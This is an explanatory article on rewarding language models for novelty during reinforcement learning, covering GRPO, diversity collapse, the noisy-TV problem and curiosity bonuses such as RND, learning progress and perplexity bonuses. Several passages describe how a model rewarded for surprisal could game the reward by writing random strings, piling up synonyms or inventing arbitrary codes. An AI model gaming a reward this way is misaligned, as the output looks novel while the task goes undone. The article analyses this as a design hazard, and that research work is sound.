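# Which kinds of novelty a language model should be rewarded for seeking

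## What does it mean to reward a language model for novelty?

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Most then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score normally reflects correctness or human preference. Some researchers add a novelty bonus, an extra reward for output that differs from some other set of outputs, regardless of how well it serves the task. They hope the bonus will stop models from settling on a handful of answers, or lead them to solutions they would otherwise almost never produce. But outputs can differ in wording, in meaning or in what the model does, and increasing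 one kind of variety can reduce another.

### How the training works

Many of the experiments on novelty use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step takes 32 questions, and the model samples 16 rollouts for each. A rollout is one complete response or, for a model that acts in an environment, one complete sequence of actions. A verifier, which is a program that checks correctness, gives every rollout a reward. It compares the final answer with the known one in mathematics and runs the code against test cases in programming.

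The algorithm turns these rewards into advantages, which express how much better a rollout did than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with negative ones. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model, and a penalty keeps it close to a reference copy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model's answers come to resemble those that passed the check. Over 10,400 such steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition,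 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Some versions leave out the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues for this because dividing by it gives extra weight to questions where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. If only 1 rollout in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 with the division and 0.94 without it.

With or without the division, if all 16 rollouts in GRPO fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group yields no gradient from the reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach, where it has the most to learn.

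### Pass@k and diversity collapse

Accuracy on one attempt is a poor measure of a model's range, so researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.05, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is about 96%. In practice nobody knows p, and using the measured success rate instead gives estimates that are too low on average. The standard estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), takes a pool of more than k samples and subtracts from 1 the chance that k of them, picked at random without repeats, would all be failures.

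Training can raise pass@k at small k while lowering it at large k. For example, on a test with two problems, a model might initially solve one with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.05, for an average pass@1 of 17.5% and an average pass@64 of about 98%. If after training it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@64 falls to 50%.

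Researchers call this narrowing diversity collapse, and something like it happens in real training runs. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5% while pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. On AIME 2025, pass@1 rose from 7.4% to 10.8% while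 pass@256 fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, though that last drop is two problems out of thirty.

A right-or-wrong reward gives a model no incentive to keep its outputs varied. If a problem has two valid methods, a model that uses each half the time gets the same reward as one that always uses the same method. Dymetman (2026) states more generally in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many output distributions achieve the maximum reward, and that under realistic conditions training tends towards a few valid outputs. Sampling drives this narrowing, because a correct method that the model already favours appears in more rollouts, receives more positive updates, and so becomes even more common.

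The narrowing may eventually damage accuracy too. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a set of rollouts that an update strengthens or weakens together. On MATH-500, strategies correspond fairly well to recognisable solution methods. They prove, under assumptions about learning rate and response length, that GRPO and two related algorithms put nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy dropped abruptly after a period of apparent success.

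Training can find something new even when pass@256 falls. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of their trained models already lay within the base models' range. But Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during ordinary training. A larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total fell despite these gains.

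Language models also produce narrow output outside mathematics. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave models each open-ended request ten times and found that GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models averaged fewer than three distinct answers per request. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, and every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. They also found a long tail of rarer words and rhymes, so the models can write with more variety than they usually do. Both groups studied finished models, which have been through several kinds of training, so their counts do not show how much of the sameness comes from reinforcement learning.

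### What a bonus might add

A novelty bonus is meant to serve two goals. The first is to help the model discover new methods. When every rollout fails and earns the same task reward, the bonus can still favor some rollouts over others, which encourages the model to try something else. *ExTra* (2026) places such bonuses in an older tradition of rewarding exploration in environments where task reward is rare. The second goal is to keep the model producing several good answers, which it can do without discovering anything new if it keeps alternating between four known methods and never finds a fifth.

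Designers already have two tools for spreading out a model's output, temperature and entropy regularization. The sampler divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. Entropy regularization adds a bonus to the training objective for the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely.

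Both tools add randomness without direction, since neither takes account of what the model has already tried. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that a model can vary its tokens freely and still follow the same underlying strategy every time. Too much randomness also makes text incoherent, which is why DeepSeek-AI lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in a later stage of training. A novelty bonus, by contrast, pushes the model away from something in particular. This distinction is less clear when the bonus rewards surprisal under the current model. The surprisal of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it, and a model's average surprisal at its own samples is its entropy, so such a bonus is closely related to entropy regularization.

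Some remedies don't measure novelty, and a novelty bonus should be judged against them. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, giving each failure a reward of −1 so that it still provided a training signal. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Cai and colleagues showed models a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems near the limit of their ability, then resumed GRPO, and raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Huang and colleagues prompted the model with several solution methods per problem and balanced its progress across them.

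### One formula, three choices

Most novelty bonuses fit a short formula, in which the weight λ sets how much novelty counts:

total reward = task reward + λ × novelty

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), for example, averages the model's internal activations over the tokens of a response, scales the result to unit length and compresses it to 256 numbers. Responses in unfamiliar regions of the resulting space get a higher score, which the method standardizes and adds to the task reward with a weight of λ = 0.1. Combining rewards this way is common. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping the model's reasoning in a single language, and accepted slightly worse performance to make the reasoning more readable.

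The formula looks simple because it leaves out how to represent a response, what to compare it with, and how to join the bonus to the task reward. The representation settles what "new" means, and four kinds recur:

- Token: the wording is improbable, as measured by surprisal.
- Embedding: the response lies far from others when a model turns each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar texts lie close together. *ExTra* measures novelty this way.
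- Semantic: the meaning, idea or strategy differs, in the judgement of a classifier, a model or a person.
- Behavioural: the model does something different or reaches a different state. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) rewards exploration in simulated household and shopping tasks, where trained agents tend to repeat actions and go round in loops.

A story that repeats the plot of an earlier one but gives the characters unusual new names expresses an old idea in new tokens. Zhang and colleagues count the two stories as equivalent, because a reader who has seen one would gain little from the other.

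The disagreement also shows up in measurements, where training can make a model more varied by one measure and less varied by another. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) scores correct rollouts on several diversity measures. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a model trained to favour unlikely solutions had about three times the base model's embedding diversity (0.1003 against 0.0320), but little more than half its score on a measure of distinct word sequences (0.2439 against 0.4463).

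Whether a response counts as novel depends on what it is compared with. A designer can compare it with other responses sampled for the same prompt, with an archive of earlier outputs, or with what the base model would probably have written. A proof by induction might be unlike the other 15 responses in its group and still be the standard textbook proof.

When a novelty bonus is added to the task reward, the weight λ on the bonus can stop mattering. If all 16 rollouts in a group are wrong, their task rewards are all 0 and their total rewards differ only by λ × novelty. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so λ cancels, and a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 10. The model then trains on novelty alone within that group, which makes outlandish wrong answers more likely and ordinary wrong answers less likely. If all 16 rollouts are correct, the same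 arithmetic makes the most conventional correct answers less likely.

Leaving out the division restores the influence of λ. Another option is a quality gate, which gives the bonus only to responses that pass a test of correctness or quality. This protects against rewarding nonsense, but a gate that requires correctness gives no bonus when every rollout fails, so it can't encourage discovery on the very problems that Cai and colleagues worry about.

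Yang and colleagues ask "what counts as novelty for a language model?" and sort six methods by whether they score single tokens or whole rollouts. Scoring single tokens takes little compute, but a model can raise its score by writing incoherently. Scores for whole rollouts come closer to capturing meaning, though Yang and colleagues leave open whether they do so reliably. Some methods in both groups reward prediction error, an idea borrowed from game-playing agents, which can get stuck on a "noisy TV", a source of endless unpredictable input. Other methods use the model's confidence instead of novelty to decide when it should explore.

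Granularity is only part of the answer, because a score for a whole rollout can still depend solely on the probability of its words. There is also little evidence for choosing among the methods. Yang and colleagues found no study that tests them on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to compare the gains reported for different kinds of novelty.

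## Why do agents rewarded for surprise get stuck on noise?

Yang and colleagues list the noisy TV among the hazards of rewarding prediction error. The problem comes from research on agents that explore games and mazes. Such an agent uses a model of its surroundings to predict what it will observe next, and it earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. In most places the reward fades as the model learns, but it never fades in front of a television showing static, because static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches.

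### Rewarding error and rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes an idea he had published shortly before: pay the agent whenever reality departs from its model's expectations. Let fₜ(s, a) be the model's prediction at time t of what follows action a in state s, and let s′ be what actually follows. The reward is the distance between them:

prediction error: r = eₜ(s, a) = ‖fₜ(s, a) − s′‖

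The agent seeks out situations that the model predicts badly, and the model trains on what the agent finds. As the model's predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the agent gets "bored", as Schmidhuber puts it, and moves on to something the model can't yet predict.

Schmidhuber saw that this breaks down where outcomes are random. The model keeps making mistakes there and the agent keeps collecting rewards, although the model will never get any better. So he proposed paying for improvement instead. In its simplest form, the agent earns the drop in error that one training step on the new observation produces:

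one-step improvement: r = eₜ(s, a) − eₜ₊₁(s, a)

Schmidhuber's own system was more elaborate. A separate module estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and the agent's reward was the change in that estimate. He tested it in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random, because the agent concentrated on states where it could still learn something. He compared the system only with random movement, so the experiment doesn't show how much better it was than an agent rewarded for prediction error.

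### The television in the maze

Improvement proved hard to measure in larger worlds. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that nobody yet knew a computationally feasible way to do it, and many researchers kept using prediction error. A television showing white noise became the usual example of what could go wrong. Pathak and colleagues take the example from Schmidhuber (2010). The computer scientist Laurent Orseau said in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that an agent he had designed in 2011 "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

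Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had first trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, rewarding them only for prediction error and not for game score. This worked surprisingly well, with one version of the agent scoring higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. They attribute this to designers building games so that progress brings new sights. Dying sends the player back to a start that the model already predicts well, so a curious agent learns to stay alive.

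Noise caused no trouble in those games, so the researchers designed a test where it would, using a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents without a curiosity reward never reached that room, while agents with a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward reliably with enough training.

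In its general form, the reward in these experiments is the surprisal of the next observation, which some novelty bonuses also measure for text. Even a perfect model cannot bring average surprisal below the entropy of the outcome. If the television has 64 equally likely channels, a model that knows this still receives log₂ 64 = 6 bits of surprisal at every press of the button, while the reward from the rest of the maze keeps shrinking. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent that causes the randomness itself can keep rewarding itself without making any progress.

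### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Prediction error reflects two kinds of uncertainty. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world.

Suppose an agent has a coin that it thinks is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. It expects heads with probability 0.75, so its expected surprisal at the next flip is 0.81 bits. If it knew which coin it had, its expected surprisal would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the two-headed one, or 0.5 bits on average. So 0.5 of the 0.81 bits are irreducible, and the other 0.31 are the information the agent expects to gain about which coin it has. Once the agent sees a tail, it knows that the coin is fair. Each later flip has 1 bit of surprisal, but the agent learns nothing from it about the coin. An agent rewarded for surprise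 therefore expects more reward per flip than it did when it still had something to learn.

Real models make it harder to separate noise from learnable patterns. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains that a model can also predict badly because it lacks information it needs, because it is too simple for the task, or because training failed to find the best predictor available. A pattern that a model cannot represent keeps producing errors just as static does, even if another model could learn it easily.

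### Changing what the agent predicts

One way to keep prediction error as a reward is to remove the noise from what the predictor has to predict. Pathak and colleagues wanted their agent to ignore things like moving leaves, which it cannot influence and which don't affect it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains a network to infer from two consecutive observations which action the agent took between them, a task known as inverse dynamics. To do this, the network has to encode whatever the agent's actions change, but encoding the leaves doesn't help. A second network then predicts these features of the next observation, and the reward is its squared error.

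This worked against noise that the agent could not influence. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a maze from the video game Doom, and the ICM agent still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

A television with a remote control gets past the filter because pressing the button changes the picture, so the picture is evidence of which action the agent took. The features only need to record that the channel changed, but training doesn't force them to leave out which channel came up. In the nine-room maze, the television also slowed agents that used inverse-dynamics features. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) found a much larger effect in MountainCar, a simple control task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the possible combinations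 of position and speed into 100 cells and measured coverage by counting how many each agent reached. When they added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers instead of its true state, coverage by an agent with inverse-dynamics features fell from 91% to 13%.

Random network distillation (RND), the method in Burda and colleagues' other 2018 paper, gives the agent a prediction problem that has no randomness in it. The researchers take a network with random weights and never train it. A predictor network learns to reproduce its outputs on the observations that the agent collects, and the reward is the predictor's remaining error:

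r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the observation, f is the fixed network and f̂ is the predictor. The predictor's error is low on observations like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so it measures unfamiliarity. The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. The best earlier methods that used no demonstrations or special access to the game had found about half.

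With RND, the reward for watching a coin flip soon disappears, because the agent sees both faces and the predictor learns the right output for each, even though the next flip is as uncertain as before. Static keeps producing reward because each picture is new to the predictor. The correct output for each picture is fixed, but the predictor would need an enormous number of examples to learn the outputs for all possible pictures.

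Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how much time such noise can waste. In one room of a four-room maze, they added a random number to the agent's observations and redrew it at every step, regardless of what the agent did. An RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as a goal-conditioned agent, which has no novelty bonus and moves towards states whose learned representations resemble that of the goal. The RND agent kept lingering there even after it had found the goal. Its success rate was less affected, falling by about 11% from 90%, compared with about 8% from 98% for the goal-conditioned agent. The two agents differ in far more than the bonus, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

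### Paying only for what the agent can learn

The 0.31 bits in the coin example are the flip's expected information gain. Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before an observation, which measures how far the observation moved them. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed an agent that maximizes information gain and showed that it does not treat noise as information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contrasts this agent with one that maximizes entropy, which noise distracts from working out what kind of environment it is in.

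*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid world where a tile next to the starting point produces random observations. The entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile. The information-seeking agent explored normally, because watching the tile would not have changed its beliefs.

Information gain is therefore the right quantity to reward in principle, but computing it requires a probability for every hypothesis about the environment. This is manageable in a small grid, but for images researchers use approximations, which Hou and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and hard to scale. In Pathak and colleagues' Doom maze without added noise, one of these approximations, VIME, averaged 46% of the maximum score and ICM averaged 100%, though the two used different learning algorithms.

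Ensemble disagreement is a simpler substitute. The agent trains several models on the same data and is rewarded for the variance of their predictions. The models disagree where they have little training data. If the next observation is a random number between −1 and 1, well-trained models all predict 0, so the disagreement vanishes even though the prediction error remains. The models take time to reach this agreement, so noise can still attract the agent early in training. In MountainCar, Hou and colleagues' ensemble agent covered 91% of the cells without the noisy action and 61% with it, holding up far better than inverse-dynamics features. The method also requires training and running several models instead of one.

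One-step improvement needs only one model, but it is measured on the observation the model has just trained on. A training step on a random picture pulls the prediction towards that picture, so the error on it drops a little even though the next picture will be just as hard to predict. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) adds that a single observation gives a very unreliable estimate of how much a model has learned.

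Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), deals with both weaknesses. It updates its model at intervals and compares successive versions:

r = expected error of the previous version − error of the current version

Both terms are logarithms of the mean squared error. Another network estimates the previous version's error from records of its past mistakes, which averages out the randomness in single observations. The current version's error comes from an observation it has not yet trained on, so the agent gains nothing when the model memorizes a picture. Hou and colleagues prove, for an idealized case with Gaussian noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

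In a simple test on images of handwritten digits, LPM's reward fell to about zero after roughly 150 steps for both predictable and random sequences. In a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, LPM visited more states than the other methods when there was noise. It reached 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle brought up random photographs. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from states seen earlier in the same episode did best.

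The MountainCar results follow a similar pattern. When Hou and colleagues added the noisy action, LPM's coverage fell from 77% to 67%, the smallest loss of any method they tested. But the ensemble's 61% is within the variation between LPM's five runs, and four of the other methods had higher coverage than LPM when there was no noise. Rewarding learning progress seems to protect exploration against noise but to produce less of it in quieter environments.

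### Subtracting the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang start from a broader goal, which is to reduce the model's total error on everything the agent has visited. Checking every past observation after each update would take too much computation, but most of the terms cancel. Suppose the model's error on some observation is 9 when the agent first encounters it, then 6, then 4, and finally 3 at the end of training. The improvements of 3, 2 and 1 add up to 6, which is simply the initial error minus the final one. For a model that has learned all it can, the final error is the noise floor, the part of the error that never goes away. This gives a reward that the agent can calculate at each step:

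error minus estimated noise floor: r = eₜ(s, a) − b(s, a)

The agent starts without a value for the noise floor b, so Curiosity-Critic trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it from the model's error just after each update. The critic's task is easier than the model's because the critic only has to learn how hard each observation is to predict. If its estimate is too low for a noisy place, the agent keeps returning there, and the extra visits supply the data that correct the estimate.

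Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30×30 grid whose cells each show a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern, and in the other half the pattern is random on every visit. The agent starts at the border, on the random side, and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's average final error on the learnable half over five runs with different random seeds.

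| What the agent earns | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor, which the researchers supplied | 1.736 |
| Error minus the estimated noise floor (Curiosity-Critic) | 1.858 |
| RND, using the agent's position | 2.220 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.348 |
| One-step improvement | 2.939 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.588 |
| RND, using the pixels | 6.842 |
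| Prediction error | 7.114 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore taught its model almost nothing about the learnable half. The agent moved into the random half within the first few thousand steps and stayed there. The Curiosity-Critic agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. The gap between the two RND agents shows how much RND depends on its input, since positions repeat and soon become familiar, while random pixel patterns almost never do.

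One-step improvement did worse than moving at random, even though it is supposed to resist noise. Random movement does well here because the grid has no walls, so a wandering agent easily drifts into the learnable half. The bonus for rarely visited cells doesn't depend on the pixels, yet it still did much worse than random movement, so noise is probably not the only reason the methods performed differently. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried Curiosity-Critic in larger environments.

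Subtracting an estimate of the noise also works only as well as the estimate. An earlier method, the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, subtracts the variance its model expects in the next observation. In Hou and colleagues' digit test, its reward took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then the reward differed between random and predictable sequences. In MountainCar, the agent covered 33% of the cells without noise and 13% with noise.

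### A language model holds the remote control

When a language model writes text, each token is an action and the text so far is the state, so the model largely decides what it observes next. If it is rewarded for surprisal, it can always earn reward by writing a random string, just as an agent with a TV remote can by changing channels.

There are 10²⁰ equally likely strings of 20 random digits, so even the best possible predictor gives each one a surprisal of log₂ 10²⁰, or about 66 bits. This stays true after the predictor has seen a million such strings. A new proof idea might also have a surprisal of 66 bits when it first appears, but only 5 bits once the predictor has learned it.

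| | Surprisal at first | Surprisal after learning | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random digits, new each time | 66 bits | 66 bits | 0 bits |
| A proof idea | 66 bits | 5 bits | 61 bits |

A surprisal reward treats the random digits and the proof idea alike at first, but later favours the digits because they still earn 66 bits each time. A learning-progress reward goes only to the proof idea, and stops once the predictor has learned it. Subtracting the noise floor from surprisal gives the same result, because the floor is 66 bits for the digits and 5 for the idea.

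The zero in the table holds only if the predictor faces new digits each time. A language model can memorize the 20 digits it has written, and their surprisal may then drop from 66 bits to almost nothing. A reward that scores the same string before and after training would count this drop as progress, and the model could earn the reward again by writing another random string. To tell memorization from learning, the designer has to check whether training on one text makes other texts easier to predict. Training on one random string doesn't help predict the next, whereas learning a proof idea helps with other proofs that use it. LPM follows the same principle by scoring each version of the model on observations it has not trained on.

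Changing what the agent predicts looks less promising for text. An inverse-dynamics network keeps whatever reveals the agent's action, and in text the action is the token, so the network would keep every random digit. An RND predictor would almost never receive the same 20 digits twice, so its error could stay high, though it might come to treat all digit strings as one familiar kind of text. Researchers have still adapted both methods to language models.

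Rewarding learning progress would not rule out every kind of empty novelty either. A model could invent one useless, arbitrary code after another and earn a reward for learning each one. Requiring patterns to be learnable, as one definition of open-endedness does, rules out pure noise but does not guarantee that they are worth learning.

No well-known study has tested learning progress as a reward for a language model's own text, though someone may have tried it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes internal rewards based on entropy, the model's confidence, majority votes among its answers and the similarity of its responses. Rewards based on confidence or majority votes give a model little reason to write random digits, but also little reason to try an unfamiliar proof.

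Testing learning progress would require training a predictor on the model's output and measuring how much the predictor improves on other texts. In the grid world, the researchers knew in advance which half was learnable and could measure the error there, but with text they would first have to decide which passages share an idea.

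## What does a model learn when improbable wording counts as new?

Scoring a response's novelty by its wording takes the least compute. Training already computes the probability of every token the model writes, so a surprisal bonus adds almost no computation and needs no judge to read the responses. Counting the word sequences that a response shares with others takes only slightly more. But neither score depends on why the text is unusual.

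### A typo, some synonyms and an idea

Suppose a model departs from its usual solution to a geometry problem in one of these ways:

- It misspells a word, which happens about once in 1,000 attempts.
- At five places it uses a synonym that had a probability of 1 in 4.
- It begins by reflecting the triangle, a step it takes about once in 1,000 attempts, and the rest follows as predictably as usual.

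Each departure has a surprisal of about 10 bits, so a surprisal bonus rewards them all equally. But rewordings are easier to produce: they turn up in nearly every rollout, and the model can keep adding them. Another 40 synonyms of the same kind add 80 bits, whereas the reflection is rewarded only once. Since training can only reinforce what appears in the rollouts, a model trained with this bonus will probably learn to reword long before it learns geometry. Yang and colleagues similarly object that token-level bonuses "conflate lexical surprise with meaningful exploration".

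Researchers who use these signals know that rewarding raw surprisal is risky, and most of their design work goes into limiting the bonus's effect.

### Perplexity with a cap

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a response for its average surprisal per token under the model being trained:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, oₜ is the token at position t, T is the length of the response and π is the model. Dai and colleagues call this a perplexity bonus, although strictly speaking perplexity is the exponential of B. They add it to the task reward r with a cap:

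total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × B)

The factor α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap as a fraction of the task reward, and the weight ω shrinks during training. The table shows an example with ω = 1, α = 1 and κ = 2, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Response | B | Bonus | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
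| Unusual wording | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Mostly gibberish | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Dai and colleagues argue from this pattern that the bonus penalises confident errors. A wrong answer to which the model gave a high probability gets the lowest total, so training suppresses it most, while a correct answer is reinforced more if the model gave it a low probability. They prove a version of this for the change in probability at each update. Ordinary entropy regularisation can't separate these cases, because entropy depends on the whole distribution and not on the token the model picked. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms) whichever one the model writes, but the surprisal is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one.

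The same arithmetic makes GRPO favour oddly worded answers in a group where every rollout is wrong, even though the cap keeps the total reward for a wrong answer negative. Giving wrong answers a reward of 0 instead of −1 avoids this, because the cap is then also 0 and only correct answers receive the bonus.

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 48.2% with GRPO and 50.6% with the bonus. Pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a gain of about two problems out of thirty. These gains depended on phasing the bonus out. With a constant weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus, and pass@16 was lower than GRPO's on all three benchmarks where they measured it. The bonus has to be removed deliberately because, like the reward from the noisy TV, it doesn't run out by itself. The best schedule kept it strong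 early on and then removed it abruptly.

The bonus also affected how well the model's confidence tracked its accuracy. Early in GRPO training, correct responses had lower perplexity than wrong ones, but the gap closed as training went on. Dai and colleagues call this calibration collapse. With the bonus, the gap remained, a benefit that doesn't require the unusual responses to contain new ideas.

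CDE has another bonus for use with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partial response. Dai and colleagues give the critic several output heads, train each on a different sample of the rollouts, and pay for the standard deviation of their predictions:

B = std(V₁, …, V_K)

This is a form of ensemble disagreement, so it rewards improbable wording only when the heads disagree about how the response will turn out. The disagreement fell during training without a schedule and was higher on problems from outside the training set, as expected of a measure of unfamiliarity. Average accuracy was 46.5% with ordinary PPO, 46.6% with two heads, 48.5% with four, and 48.6% with sixteen.

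### Prediction error, token by token

Other researchers have adapted the curiosity methods from games. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work with RLHF, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. Their method, CD-RLHF, uses a small network to predict how each new token will change the hidden state of a language model, and pays for the error in the manner of ICM:

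bonus = 0 if the token is among the k most probable, otherwise ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖

Here s′ is the text including the new token, φ(s′) is an encoding of the hidden state it produces, and φ̂(s′) is the prediction. Appending a known token to a known text has only one possible result, so the result isn't random like static, and a good enough predictor would make no errors. The remaining error shows how far a two-layer network falls short of reproducing the state of a much larger one, which may have little to do with whether an idea is new.

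Sun and colleagues set k = 1, so the model gets a bonus only when it picks a token other than its most probable one, which happens for about 20% of tokens. When they dropped this condition in a summarization task and gave the bonus for every token, diversity stayed about the same, but the average score from the reward model fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

They sampled ten responses per prompt and measured diversity in two ways, by the share of distinct word sequences and by the similarity of the responses' embeddings. On TL;DR, a task of summarizing online posts, ordinary RLHF reduced diversity on both measures. The table shows what share of each loss the bonus prevented, calculated from their results.

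| Model | Loss of distinct word sequences prevented | Loss of embedding diversity prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma-7B | 8% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 11% |

The bonus restored diversity in wording more than in meaning, at least as far as embeddings capture meaning. The gap was wider on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Three of the four models produced more distinct word sequences there than before RLHF, but all four were still less diverse than before as measured by embedding similarity.

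The added variety still had some value. Human judges more often picked the bonus-trained models' responses as the more diverse set, and reward-model scores barely changed. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of questions outside the training data, GPT-4 gave all four models higher scores when they were trained with the bonus than without it.

### Prediction error for a whole response

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies RND to complete responses, using a method called i-MENTOR that a later version of the paper renames IMAGINE. Scoring every partial response would be slow, because five responses to one question contained 2,434 of them. It would also favour longer responses, because short openings recur constantly in the predictor's input and long continuations rarely do. The method therefore computes one prediction error for the question and complete response together, then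 rescales it to between 0 and 1 within each batch.

Only wrong answers earn the bonus, and it joins the calculation after GRPO has worked out the advantages:

new advantage = GRPO advantage + α × γ / (γ + n) × rescaled RND error

Here n is the training step. Gao and colleagues set α = 0.5 and γ = 40, so the largest possible bonus falls from 0.5 to about 0.07 over 250 steps. Because the bonus is added at this point, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't inflate it. In a group of five with one correct answer, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 (ignoring a small reward for correct formatting). At the start of training, the bonus could cancel this penalty for the most novel wrong answer in the batch, but could not make its advantage positive. If all five answers are wrong, their advantages differ only by the bonus.

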